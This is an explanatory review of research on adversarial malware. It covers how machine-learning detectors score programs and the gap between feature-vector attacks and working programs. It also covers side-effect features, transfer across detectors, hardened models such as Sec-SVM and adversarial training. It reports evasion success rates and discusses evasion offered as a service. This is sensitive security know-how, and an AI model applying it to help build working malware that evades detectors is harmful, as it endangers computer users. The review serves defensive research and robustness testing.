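# Adversarial malware: why evading a detector without breaking the program is hard, and what that means for testing robustness

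## How malware detectors score programs and what an evasion attack must do

Malware is software designed to do harm, such as stealing passwords, encrypting files for ransom or giving someone else control of a computer. Antivirus products have long recognised it by signatures, which are short byte patterns that analysts pick out of known samples. Signatures work poorly on programs that no analyst has seen, and Microsoft reported blocking 4.5 million new malware files a day in 2025 (Saul, Chia and colleagues, *Trident*, 2026). Vendors therefore add machine-learning models, which learn from large collections of labelled files to estimate whether an unfamiliar program is malicious.

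Adversarial malware is a malicious program that an attacker has altered so that a detector scores it as harmless. The altered program must still install, run and do its damage, but the changes that would lower its score most may also break it. Researchers disagree about how far this requirement protects defenders, and much of the disagreement depends on how detectors work.

### From file to verdict

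A learned detector first reduces a program to a fixed list of numbers, its feature vector. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) write this step as x = φ(z), where z is the program, φ is the feature mapping and x is the vector. A second function, h, turns the vector into a score, and the detector raises an alarm when h(x) exceeds a threshold t.

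Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) built a detector of this kind in *EMBER2024*. They gathered 3.2 million files that first appeared between September 2023 and December 2024 on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. For each Windows program they computed 2,568 numbers, including the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, the entries in its headers and the number of certificates in its digital signature. They used a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. They trained it on files from the first 52 weeks and tested it on files from the last 12. The model caught 94.48% of the malware while flagging 1% of the harmless files.

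They also set aside 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal had flagged at first. In the ordinary test, a randomly chosen malicious file outscored a randomly chosen harmless one 99.7% of the time. With malware from this set, the figure was 95.4%. Joyce and colleagues conclude that such models struggle with the same files that the antivirus products missed.

Developers must choose the threshold because training does not determine it. They usually set a target false-positive rate, such as 0.1% of harmless files, and move the threshold until the model meets it, as *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020) describes. The choice greatly affects how a detector performs. In *Don't Trust Us* (2026), a study of Android malware, a detector with a fixed threshold of 0.5 caught 65.7% of the malware, and 93.1% of its alarms were correct. After the researchers tuned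 the model and lowered the threshold, it caught 84.2%, but only 84.6% of its alarms were correct.

False alarms matter so much because most files are harmless. Saul and colleagues gave a frontier language model reports on the behaviour of 500 malicious and 500 harmless programs. It caught 96.2% of the malware and wrongly flagged 8.8% of the harmless programs, so about nine in ten of its alarms were right. At the same rates, a million files of which 1,000 were malicious would produce 962 correct alarms and nearly 88,000 false ones. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about half of the alarms would be false. Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes researchers who made this mistake when trying to pick malicious commands out of a computer's ordinary activity,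 and who got far more false alarms than they had expected.

Single errors can also be harmful. The 2020 study on false positives concerned 58 harmless Office files, most from two widely used financial tools, that a production detector kept flagging through several versions of its model. Customers considered the files critical to their work. Raising the threshold enough to clear them would have made the detector pass almost every file as harmless.

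A threshold can also become outdated. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained a tree model on three months of Windows files and set its threshold for a 0.1% false-alarm rate. Over the following eleven months, the model ranked malicious files above harmless ones almost as well as before, but in two of those months the false-alarm rate at that threshold was 0.35% and 0.62%.

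To evade a detector, an attacker only has to lower a program's score below t, and the program need not look harmless. A stricter limit on false alarms raises t, so malware needs a smaller drop in score to get through. A detector will therefore usually look more robust in a test at 1% false alarms than at 0.1%. Researchers often report results at 1%, but according to Joyce and colleagues, many real tasks require less than 0.1%.

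### What a detector reads

Static detectors examine a file without running it. Dynamic detectors run the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records which processes it starts, which files it creates or deletes and which system settings it changes. Saul and colleagues argue that attackers can change a file's contents fairly easily, but that changing its behaviour without giving up the intended harm is much harder.

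Detecting malware by its behaviour is not easy, though. In tests on Windows malware from 2019 and 2020, behavioural rules caught 94.2% of the malware with a false alarm rate of 1.6%, while a static tree model caught 93.6% with a rate of only 0.1%. A majority vote among the static model, the behavioural rules and a language model did better than any of them, catching 96.4% with a rate of 0.03%. Over a year, the static model's F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms in one number, fell from 0.975 to 0.91, while the vote's score held steady. These tests covered ordinary change in malware over time and included no attacks on the detectors.

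Sandboxes are slow as well, and some malware recognises them and hides its malicious behaviour. Vendors appear to respond by arranging their detectors in layers. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built an open version of such a system in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*. It checks signatures first, which takes hundredths of a second, then runs a static model, which takes fractions of a second. The static model uses two thresholds to pass files that score very low, block those that score very high and send the rest to a behavioural model, which can take several seconds per file. This saves time, but it also lets attackers avoid the behavioural check by getting their malware to score below the lower threshold.

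Experts chose the features for the EMBER2024 model, while other models learn their own from a file's raw bytes. One such model, the transformer network in *Bytes to Threats* (2026), reached 98.35% accuracy, but its false-positive rate of 1.94% is about twenty times what many tasks allow.

Raw-byte models can also learn patterns unrelated to whether a program is malicious. Canale trained one on Windows files, and it caught 99.92% of malware at 0.1% false alarms. Canale then trained it again without a group of harmless programs built with the same compiler tools. The network gave many of the omitted programs near-certain malware scores, and at false-alarm rates of 1% or lower it caught no malware. A tree model that used structural features still caught 99.2%. The raw-byte network had apparently learned to recognise the tools that built the harmless files.

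*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 Windows detectors trained on the same data. Those using hand-built features did better on almost every measure, including resistance to adversarial programs. The comparison also included certifiable models, which take a vote over noisy copies or separate chunks of a file to guarantee that small changes will not alter the verdict.

### Programs, vectors and success rates

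In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input to a trained model so that the model gives the wrong answer. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes this from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model's training. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observe in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that malware defenders care about malicious programs that pass as benign and may not care about the reverse.

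An attack can take place in either of two spaces. The problem space contains actual programs, which must install, run and behave as intended. The feature space contains the vectors a detector computes from those programs. A feature-space attack looks for a change δ to a program's vector x that brings the score h(x + δ) below the threshold. A problem-space attack must produce a real program z′ that behaves like the original and whose vector φ(z′) scores below the threshold.

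An attack that succeeds in feature space does not automatically produce a working program that evades the detector, because the feature mapping usually cannot be inverted. For example, many different files can share the same byte counts, since the counts omit the order of the bytes. Other combinations of feature values may match no working program. When an attacker edits a real program, the changes needed to keep it valid also tend to alter other features unintentionally. Models that read raw bytes narrow the gap between feature space and actual programs, because their input is nearly the file itself, but arbitrary byte changes can still stop the file from running.

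Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of originally detected malware that the detector scores as harmless after alteration. If a detector catches 900 of 1,000 malicious programs and 450 of those 900 get through once altered, the rate is 50%. The 100 it missed from the start do not count because they evaded detection without the attack. Some studies report the complement, the detector's accuracy on altered malware. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, treat 83.45% accuracy on altered malware as an attack success rate of 16.55%. Their study works on feature vectors, so the rate counts vectors that the detector scores as harmless. A separate test is needed to check whether each vector corresponds to a working program.

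### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it but may be able to submit files and see the verdicts. NIST places gray-box attackers in between. They might know which features a detector uses but not the values the model learned.

An attacker may know some parts of a real product but not others. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues tested their layered detector against four attackers. The weakest knew nothing about the detector and practised on a stand-in model, another had extracted the signatures, a third had the static model, and the strongest had both. These cases are plausible because vendors often install signatures and static models on customers' machines. Attackers who knew more evaded the system more effectively. The researchers did not test attacks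 on the behavioural layer because they lacked stable tools, so their results do not show how well that layer itself resists attack.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is complete, using knowledge of the defence and restricted only by the threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In a simple malware example from Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, a defender adds a second model to detect signs of tampering. An oblivious attacker, unaware of the second model, tries only to evade the malware detector and may well be caught by the second model, while an adaptive attacker looks for a change that evades both.

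Security researchers judge a defence by how well it withstands an adaptive attacker, a practice that comes from cryptography. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a system should remain secure even if its opponents know how it works. Carlini and colleagues don't let the defender keep the design secret, but they allow a small secret, comparable to an encryption key, if the defender can easily replace it and attackers cannot extract it by querying the system.

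Calling a defence robust means claiming that no attack within the stated limits will succeed. The failure of an attack built for another detector is weak evidence for that claim, since the attack may simply fit the new detector badly. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), an adaptive attack should almost always do substantially better than an oblivious one, so if the two perform alike, the adaptive attack was probably poor.

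Few criminals have a complete copy of the detector. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical and cites a study of a commercial phishing detector in which the evasive pages relied on simple tricks such as cropping and blurring. White-box results, which assume such a copy, are therefore best read as a worst case. But attackers do adapt without inside knowledge. Saul and colleagues cite research showing that malware authors often submit early versions to public scanning services and revise them until no scanner flags them.

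### Why malware is unlike images

Much of the research on evasion concerns images, and its definitions fit malware badly. For images, researchers usually require the altered input x′ to stay close to the original x, written as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is the distance between the two and ε is the maximum allowed. For example, ε may limit how much any pixel's value can change. The limit is meant to keep changes too small for a person to notice, on the assumption that such changes cannot alter what the picture shows.

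Malware has no viewer of this kind to satisfy. Carlini and colleagues point out that the changes need not be small, as long as the program keeps its malicious behaviour and evades the detector. The altered file can be much larger than the original and look quite different. The attacks in EXE-Bench range from changing a few bytes to adding megabytes. Appearance can still matter somewhat, since an analyst may open a suspicious program by hand, and Pierazzi and colleagues list plausibility to a human among the conditions a realistic attack should meet.

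An attack on a malware detector must preserve the program's behaviour rather than stay within a distance cap, and this is harder to check. No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave the same way. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore treat semantics as preserved if the original and altered programs give the same results on every test in a chosen suite. A suite with too few tests can miss changes in the program's behaviour.

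A malware attacker can make much larger changes than an image attacker but has fewer kinds of change to choose from. An image attacker can set each pixel independently to any value from 0 to 255, and the result is still an image. In a program, the attacker may be able to add certain features, such as calls to the operating system, but not remove them.

Researchers draw three different conclusions from the requirement that modified malware must still work. Some think it makes evasion hard, because many changes to a feature vector that lower a detector's score correspond to no working program. On this view, detectors are safer than tests on feature vectors suggest. Others think attackers still have enough workable changes to evade detection, so the requirement only slows them down. A third view is that defenders can use the requirement by building detectors around properties that attackers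 cannot change without breaking their own programs.

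## The view that keeping malware working is a real barrier

Researchers who see the need to keep malware working as a real barrier point to the gap between the program an attacker edits and the vector a detector scores. Pierazzi and colleagues described this gap formally, in terms that later work still uses, but they also showed that attackers can often bridge it.

### From a vector back to a program

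An attacker who has found a feature vector that better evades the detector must then find a program that produces it, which means inverting the feature mapping φ. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. For software, φ usually has no inverse, and the attacker's difficulty comes from vectors that match no program. For example, a vector could combine a file size of ten kilobytes with a hundred kilobytes of text, which no real file could have.

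Image classifiers have no exact inverse either, but the network that turns pixels into internal features is differentiable, so an attacker can calculate how a tiny change in each pixel will move the score and adjust the image accordingly. Feature extraction for programs is rarely differentiable. An Android app either requests access to the camera or doesn't, so that feature jumps from 0 to 1 and has no slope. The attacker may learn which features the detector weighs most heavily and still not know which edit to the program would change them. The attacker therefore has to search by changing the program, computing the new feature vector, checking the score and trying again.

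The same gap exists for detectors that monitor behaviour. *Tarallo* (2025) studies models that take as input the sequence of requests a running program makes to the operating system. Its experiments test separately whether an altered sequence fools the model and whether an altered program, when run again, produces a sequence that fools it.

*REPLICANT* (2026) points out that an attacker can also avoid working backward from features to a program by starting with program edits whose effects on the features are already known. But this limits the attacker to the available edits, which usually don't include some of the most useful ones.

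### Why features are easier to add than to remove

Many of malware's suspicious features are necessary for it to work. A program that steals text messages must be able to read them, and if the attacker deletes that ability, the theft stops. The attacker can remove a feature only if something else can do the same job. Adding features is much safer, because a program can carry extra material that never affects what it does. Pierazzi and colleagues allowed only additions in their attack, to be sure of leaving the malicious function intact.

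In their notation, the attacker's change δ must lie between a lower and an upper limit for each feature. For a feature that the attacker can add but not remove, the lower limit is zero. The effect is easiest to see in a linear detector, which gives every feature a weight and adds up the weights of those present. Features typical of malware have positive weights, and features typical of harmless programs have negative ones. The attacker can't take away any positive weight already in the score and can only add negative ones, so the lowest score within reach is

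h(x) + the sum of all negative weights on features the program does not yet have.

If that figure is above the threshold t, no attack that only adds features can succeed. Whether it is depends on the detector. The Android detector that Pierazzi and colleagues studied kept 10,000 features, and in a model of that size, the features an attacker can add may have a large total negative weight. The add-only rule protects most when a detector gives little negative weight to features typical of harmless programs.

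### Four conditions on a realistic attack

Pierazzi and colleagues set out four constraints that any attack on real programs has to meet. The attacker is limited to available transformations, which are edits that can be made automatically, such as adding code but not deleting it. The edits must preserve semantics, meaning that tests show the program's behaviour is unchanged. The altered program must look plausible to a human inspector, which researchers have often had to check by asking experts. The attack must also be robust to preprocessing, so that it still works after any automatic cleaning the defender may apply before a model analyses the file, such as stripping out code that never runs.

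An edit has to satisfy all four requirements at once, and this is much of the argument for the barrier view. When Pierazzi and colleagues checked three earlier attacks on malware detectors against these requirements, each fell short on at least one. One attack only added entries to an app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions, and a defender could remove these by looking for permissions the app never uses. Another left traces that simple checks would find without any machine learning. The third may have changed the programs' behaviour substantially, which could explain why so many of the altered apps failed.

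The last constraint also separates lasting weaknesses from temporary ones. One detector of malicious PDF files relied on whether a file contained font objects. An attacker can exploit that easily, but defenders usually remove such features first when they improve the model. Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*, the expanded journal version of the work, replace robustness to preprocessing with "absent artifacts", which requires the attack to leave no telltale traces.

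Some of these requirements cannot be expressed as limits on the feature vector. For instance, an attacker may want the altered program to be about as large as ordinary harmless ones, but the detector's features may not record size. The rules for real programs are therefore stricter than any that could be written for vectors alone.

### Side-effect features

Suppose an attacker wants the detector to see one more call to the operating system. The call needs valid parameters, and the program must import whatever the call depends on. Combining two pieces of code may also force the attacker to rename things that clash or to declare new components. Each of these steps can change further features. Pierazzi and colleagues call them side-effect features, meaning features that change only because the program has to satisfy the constraints. If δ is the intended change and η the side effects, the altered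 program z′ has the vector

φ(z′) = x + δ + η.

The detector's weights determine which δ the attacker wants, but η depends on what the program needs to work. These side effects can therefore raise or lower the score. The same addition may also have different side effects in different programs.

To calculate η exactly before changing a program, the attacker would need a formula for everything that makes the program valid, from its syntax to how it looks when inspected. No such formula exists for the general case. Because the mapping φ is neither invertible nor differentiable, the attacker can be sure of the final score only by making the change and measuring the result.

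Attackers can still estimate the side effects of adding code to an app. In their Android attack, Pierazzi and colleagues first tried each piece of code in a nearly empty app and recorded which features came with it. *DroidBreaker* (2026) describes side effects as difficult to track, but its attack includes a model of them. Side effects become more predictable as attackers gather measurements.

### Why a perfect vector loses something on the way

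A maximum-confidence attack looks for the vector with the lowest score that the rules for vectors permit, and doesn't stop as soon as it gets under the threshold. Pierazzi and colleagues observe that such an attack never gains confidence when the attacker carries it over to a real program. The reason is simple. Every working program the attacker can make has a vector that obeys the rules for vectors, but some vectors that obey those rules have no working program. The attacker is therefore choosing from a smaller set, and the lowest score in a smaller set can't be below the lowest score in the larger set that contains it. If δ* is the best change to the vector, then for every working variant z′

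h(φ(z′)) ≥ h(x + δ*).

The two sides are equal when the best vector belongs to a working program. The inequality assumes that the analyst's rules for vectors cover everything attackers can do. If the analyst treats a feature as fixed and attackers find a way to change it, a real program may do better than the supposed optimum. The inequality also assumes that the search found the true minimum, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. No similar inequality holds for an attack that aims only just below the threshold, and the side effects may help or hurt it.

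In a made-up example, a detector flags any program that scores above 3, and a malicious program scores 6. The attacker finds a change to the vector that lowers the score to 2, which a test on vectors would count as a successful evasion. But to keep the program working, the attacker also has to include some extras that the detector associates with malware, and these add 2 to the score. The finished program scores 4, so the detector still catches it.

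The attacker was only 1 point below the threshold, and the extras added 2. If they had added 1 or less, or happened to look harmless to the detector, the program would have evaded it. An attacker who expects the extras can also aim lower. A change that takes off 6 would bring the vector to 0 and the finished program to 2, which is under the threshold. How much the defender gains from the malware having to keep working therefore depends on how far the attacker's available edits can lower the score. In the Android experiments by Pierazzi and colleagues, they could lower it enough to evade detection for every detected app that the software managed to process.

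### When no working variant evades

An attacker whose first altered program fails can try others, and a determined one may try thousands. The case for a real barrier would be strongest if no altered version both worked and evaded the detector. Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, argues that this can happen. Rullo asks whether defenders can count on generating evasive variants to train on when a new malware family appears and they have only a handful of samples.

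Let V(m) be the set of all variants of a malicious program m that keep its function, and let D be the detector. The variants that evade form a subset, which Rullo writes as

E(m, D) = { m′ in V(m) : D scores m′ as harmless }.

An attacker can't alter malware by small continuous changes, as with an image, because each variant must be a whole program that still does the original damage. A detector may correctly flag every such variant, in which case no search can succeed, whatever its method or number of attempts. Rullo adds that even when some variants evade the detector, no fixed number of attempts is enough for every combination of program, detector and attack, because the first success may come arbitrarily late.

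Both points are correct, but they show only that evasion can fail. A detector that flags every file also makes E(m, D) empty, but nobody could use it. Defenders need to know how often the set is empty for a detector with a tolerable rate of false alarms, and the argument doesn't address that. V(m) is also enormous, since it includes programs written from scratch to do the same damage. Any given attack reaches only a small part of V(m), so a failed attack is weak evidence that the whole set contains no evader.

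Rullo's experiments give some idea of the frequency. The tests used five samples from each of 57 families of Windows malware, and a neural network that reads raw bytes. Rullo applied 11 published attack techniques to each sample and counted a variant as evasive when the network put the probability of malice below 0.5. The techniques kept running after their first success, so one sample could yield many variants.

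Nine of the 11 techniques produced no evasive variant for more than half of the 285 samples. The failure rate ranged from 3.5% for the best technique to 99% for the worst. But only 1.7% of the samples, about five programs, yielded no evasive variant under any technique, and every family yielded at least one. The techniques produced 4,336 variants in total, or about 15 per sample. Rullo reports an average of 1.383 per real sample, but that figure is the average for each technique.

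These results support the barrier view for an attacker with one method but weaken it for an attacker with many. The true share of samples without an evader could be higher than 1.7%, because Rullo never ran the variants to check that they still worked. Training data doesn't have to run, but Rullo acknowledges that such a check could have ruled out some variants. The share could also be lower, because the search budgets were small, at 15 rounds for some techniques and 80 for others, and a longer search might have found evaders for the remaining five samples. The experiment used raw-byte networks, for which the gap between vector and program is unusually narrow. It didn't include detectors with hand-built features, which might leave more samples without an evader.

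### Whether altered programs fool other detectors

Adversarial images made for one classifier often fool another. If altered malware rarely fools a second detector, an attacker without access to the defender's model is much worse off, and a defender with several detectors is better off. Salman, Zhao and colleagues tested this on Windows programs in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024), using three very different detectors: a neural network that reads raw bytes, of a design first published in 2017; a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, using hand-built features; and a matcher that cuts a file into chunks, computes a short fingerprint of each and looks for similar files in a database.

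The researchers altered 3,362 malicious programs to evade each of three detectors in turn, using changes designed to preserve the programs' behaviour. They then ran all three detectors on the altered files. The table gives the share of malware each detector caught before and after the changes.

| Detector the attack aimed at | Malicious files | Raw-byte network | Random forest | Fingerprint matcher |
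|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-byte network | 2,765 | 80% → 38% | 77% → 74% | 100% → 97% |
| Random forest | 1,148 | 84% → 84% | 60% → 46% | 100% → 96% |
| Fingerprint matcher | 1,889 | 81% → 81% | 85% → 75% | 100% → 17% |

The attacks worked mainly against the detector they targeted. The largest drop for a detector that was not the target was ten percentage points, for the random forest when the attack targeted the matcher. The raw-byte network lost more than half of its detections when it was the target, but none when the attack targeted either of the other two.

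The file counts differ because the attack software couldn't handle every program. It processed 82% of the malware when attacking the raw-byte network, 56% when attacking the matcher and 34% when attacking the random forest. Salman and colleagues left the rest out of the results. An attacker who needs a particular program to get through would count those as failures, which supports the barrier view. But the causes included a limit on file size, a tool that couldn't analyse some files and errors in the researchers' setup. Better engineering could remove many of these causes.

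The matcher's database held the original versions of the test files, so its 100% score on those originals was guaranteed. After the files were altered, it only had to recognise each one as a close relative of a file in the database. This is a fair model of how defenders track known malware, but the scores are weak evidence of how well the matcher would detect malware that nobody has seen.

Salman and colleagues conclude that defenders can weaken such attacks by combining detectors through a majority vote. Their figures support this only in part. On the 606 malicious files that the software could process for all three targets, the majority vote caught 94% of the originals, 95% of the files altered to evade the random forest, and 76% of those altered to evade the raw-byte network. It caught only 54% of the files altered to evade the matcher, which had been the most reliable of the three detectors.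 When the matcher missed a file, the other two both had to flag it. Flagging a file whenever at least one detector did so caught at least 98% in every case, but it also flagged 40% of unaltered harmless files.

When these files were sent to VirusTotal, the share of scanners that flagged the malware dropped markedly for all three sets of alterations, so changes aimed at research models also worked against some commercial products. Most of the malware was still flagged by at least half of the scanners.

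Salman and colleagues expected that an attacker who changed more of a file to beat several detectors at once would make the tampering easier to spot. They trained a tree model to tell altered files from originals. Among the files altered to evade the matcher, it recognised all 20 of the most heavily changed and wrongly flagged one of 20 originals, but it did no better than guessing on the 20 least changed. The size of the change wasn't the only factor, since the model also recognised over 99% of the files altered to evade the raw-byte network, most of which differed little from their originals. However, it had trained on examples of the same alteration method, and a defender facing a new method would have no such examples.

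### Later evidence on carry-over

Evasive changes carry over poorly from one detector to another, and the need to keep programs working is only part of the reason. Salman and colleagues attribute much of this to their three detectors using different features, and they note that earlier studies found better carry-over between models that shared a feature set. A change chosen for its effect on one detector's features affects another's more or less by accident.

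Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, provide a rough check on this view because they dropped the requirement that the malware keep working. They described each Windows file with 30 numbers, trained a random forest on them, and trained a neural network to imitate the forest's verdicts. They then altered the vectors to fool the network and tested them on the forest, without building any programs. The most effective attack raised the forest's error rate on the test vectors from 11.8% to 52.9%. The higher figure isn't an attack success rate as defined earlier, because it includes errors the forest made before the attack and harmless files that the attack made look malicious. Even so, the forest classified nearly half of the test vectors correctly, although the attacker could change every feature and had trained the network on the forest's own verdicts.

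Alevcan and colleagues call their result an upper-bound estimate because real programs would allow fewer changes. This is reasonable for the attacks they ran, but other attacks could exceed the estimate. The inequality for maximum-confidence attacks applies to the best possible change against the target itself, whereas they optimised against a stand-in. The more thorough of two attacks transferred less well to the target, at 45.2%, which they attribute to its fitting the stand-in too closely.

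After retraining the final layer of the raw-byte network on artificial malware vectors, Rullo tested it on 1,961 actual files altered to evade the earlier version, and it caught 96% of them. The false alarm rate rose from under 1% to between 1% and 8%, so part of the gain came from the detector flagging files more readily. Rullo also summarises a September 2026 evaluation of Windows detectors by Zainab and colleagues, who found that how well altered malware transferred varied substantially across models and datasets. That fits badly with any general rule that altered malware fails to transfer, and the 2024 result looks more like one point in a wide range.

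Attackers also don't have to rely only on variants transferring from a stand-in model to the real detector. *REPLICANT* uses a stand-in model to learn which changes tend to work, then uses the real detector's responses to choose the next change. If a variant fails to transfer, an attacker who can submit files and see the verdicts can try again, unless attempts are limited or the defender notices them.

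## The view that working malware can still evade detection

Researchers who hold the opposing view accept that many evasive feature vectors match no working program. But they argue that an attacker needs only one that does, and they expect attackers to find it with little effort.

### Why the size of a change costs the attacker little

Malware attackers, unlike image attackers, need not keep their changes small. Some defences nevertheless work by forcing the attacker to change more. Sec-SVM, a hardened version of the Android research detector DREBIN, is one of them. Both are linear models that record each feature as present or absent. An ordinary linear model tends to rely heavily on a few features, so a handful of changes can reverse its verdict. Sec-SVM caps the size of every weight at some value k, which spreads the decision over many features. To bring a score h(x) down to the threshold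 t, the attacker must then change at least

(h(x) − t) / k

features. In a made-up case where the program scores 4 points above the threshold and the cap is 0.2, that means at least 20 features. Without the cap, one feature with a weight of −4 would have been enough.

The detector in this example would stop every attack that changed no more than 10 features, but nothing in the problem space sets that limit, and adding 20 features may take an attacker little more effort than adding one. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that researchers who measure an attacker's effort by the size of the change in the feature vector overestimate how robust Sec-SVM is.

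The second argument is that an attacker could add as much unused code as it takes to evade the detector, since that code should not affect what the malware does. Static detectors often can't tell whether a given piece of code will ever run.

An attacker may also need only one evasive variant, so the defender has to catch them all. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 60 attempts would succeed about 95% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because if one variant of a program fails, similar ones may fail for the same reason. Even so, a low success rate per attempt protects a defender only when attempts take a lot of resources or are limited in number.

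Pierazzi and colleagues also prove a condition under which the need for working programs would give no protection at all. Suppose that for every feature i and every amount v, the attacker knows a valid edit that turns the vector x into x′ with

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + v, and x′ⱼ = xⱼ for every other feature j.

If an attacker could change each feature alone without breaking the program, they could build any feature vector one feature at a time, and every successful attack on vectors would yield a working program. This condition is unrealistic for software, because an edit seldom changes one feature without side effects on others. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so an attack may succeed without it.

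### The Android experiment

To see how often real attacks succeed, Pierazzi and colleagues collected Android apps from 2017 and 2018. They counted an app as harmless if no scanner on VirusTotal flagged it and as malicious if at least four did, and they discarded the cases in between. That left 152,632 harmless and 17,625 malicious apps. They trained both detectors on a random two-thirds and kept the rest for testing.

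The researchers split the apps randomly into training and test sets, although this is usually a poor way to test a malware detector because the model can learn from apps newer than those it must judge. If the test apps had all been newer than the training apps, some would have evaded detection simply because malware had changed, and the researchers could not have separated that effect from the attack's. The random split also makes the attacker's task harder, since a detector tends to be more confident about apps that resemble its training data.

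The test set contained 5,952 malicious apps. Before any attack, the standard detector caught 5,330 of them (90%), while the hardened one caught only 4,108 (69%). The hardened detector therefore missed 1,222 more malicious apps, about a fifth of the test set.

The researchers altered only the apps that each detector had caught. In one version, an app's score had to fall just below the detection threshold, and in the other it had to fall further, to a score typical of harmless apps.

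| Detector | Aim | Malware caught before the attack | Altered and scored as harmless | Lost to software errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Just below the threshold | 5,330 | 89.5% | 10.5% |
| Standard | Well below | 5,330 | 85.0% | 15.0% |
| Hardened | Just below the threshold | 4,108 | 80.4% | 19.6% |
| Hardened | Well below | 4,108 | 73.3% | 26.7% |

Pierazzi and colleagues report a success rate of 100%, because every app that their software finished altering evaded the detector. The rate was between 73% and 90% of all the malware that the detectors had caught. They attribute the remaining failures to bugs in a research tool, such as problems writing out large apps built for older versions of Android, rather than to any theoretical limit.

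That is plausible, and a criminal with better software might do better. But the share of failures more than doubled between the easiest setting and the hardest, where the attack had to add the most. Large alterations seem to give the software more chances to go wrong, so some of the difficulty of keeping an app working may show up as failed builds. One of the earlier attacks that Pierazzi and colleagues criticised had much more trouble with this. It broke most of the apps it altered, usually after about ten changes, whereas evading Sec-SVM takes more than 50 on average. The hardened detector would probably have worked against that attack, because the apps would have broken before they evaded it.

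Some additions that brought in a harmless-looking feature also brought in so many suspicious ones that the score went up. The researchers discarded these additions, and enough useful ones remained.

Side effects may even have helped the attacker. Pierazzi and colleagues compared the altered apps with harmless ones on properties such as size, code complexity and number of permissions. The vast majority fell within the range that covers 99.7% of harmless apps, but that range is wide, and the researchers present the comparison only as a rough check. More tellingly, the apps altered to evade the hardened detector looked much like those altered to evade the standard one, although their feature vectors had changed considerably more. One likely reason is that a single addition to a program can change many features at once. If so, a defence that forces attackers to change more features may require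 them to change the program only slightly more.

Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes. Working out what to add was almost instant, and nearly all of the time went into rebuilding the app. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude from these times that "adversarial-malware as a service" is a realistic threat, meaning that a skilled group could sell evasion to criminals who lack the expertise. They contrast it with obfuscation, the older practice of scrambling code to hide its purpose. Antivirus companies often treat obfuscation itself as a warning sign, so using it on a large scale can draw attention. Adding code of the kind found in ordinary apps is less likely to do so.

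The attackers in this experiment knew the detector's exact weights. A real service would have to steal or approximate them, and repeat part of its preparation whenever the vendor retrained the model. The target was also a single static model, with no behavioural check behind it. The estimate of a few minutes per app therefore applies to a service that already has a good copy of the detector.

### Intact by design

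Pierazzi and colleagues rely on the design of their attack to keep the malware working. They also installed and started the altered apps on a phone emulator, which they call a smoke test because they couldn't explore every path through each app. An app that opens normally may still have lost the code that steals messages, particularly if that code waits for an instruction from a remote server.

The argument from unused code holds only if the attacker's software leaves everything else as it was. That is an assumption until somebody runs the altered program and confirms that it still does its damage. The software in this experiment visibly failed on 10% to 27% of the apps, so it may also have made errors that nobody noticed. The 100% success rate therefore means that every finished app scored as harmless, but the evidence that each one still worked as malware is weaker.

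### What the extended version added

In the expanded journal version, Cortellazzi and colleagues tested the attack on about 150,000 apps from 2016 and 2018. Working variants again evaded both the standard and the hardened detector, and each took a few minutes to produce. The conclusion about evasion as a service did not change. They also examined whether adversarial training would stop the attack.

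A defender who uses adversarial training looks for altered versions of the training malware that the current model gets most wrong, and then adjusts the model to classify them correctly. In symbols, the defender chooses the model's parameters θ to solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed x′ of the loss on x′ ],

where the loss measures how wrong the model is. Much depends on which x′ the defender allows. They can be any vectors within a set distance of the original, or only vectors that belong to realistic programs.

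Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, write that the extended study, which shares several authors with theirs, provided evidence that training on realistic samples helps a detector stay accurate on ordinary files and makes it more robust. When Bostani and colleagues varied the data, features, models and training settings on Android malware, the benefit for accuracy held up, but the gain in robustness depended on the combination. They argue that linear models, the type that Pierazzi and colleagues attacked, may be poorly suited to adversarial training. A linear model has little flexibility, so adjusting it to catch new altered samples can undo what it learned from earlier ones.

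They also advise researchers to compare each model's robustness before and after adversarial training. A detector that catches 60% of altered malware after the training has gained little if it caught 55% before. Defenders therefore can't assume that adversarial training will fix the weakness that the Android attack exposed.

### Detectors that watch behaviour

Adding unused code does nothing against a dynamic detector, so the attacker has to make the program do something extra while it runs. *Tarallo* tests whether this is feasible for Windows malware, using attacks that can only add requests to the operating system. The attacks target two recurrent neural networks, which read the sequence of requests step by step.

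They first attacked the recorded sequences without building any programs. When the attack could lengthen a sequence by at most 20%, it fooled the detector in 97% to 98% of cases, compared with 57% to 65% for an earlier method. Requests added at random fooled it in about 27% of cases under the same limit, and in about 70% when the limit was 70%. The attack's high success rates therefore partly reflect a weak detector, since even random additions often fooled it.

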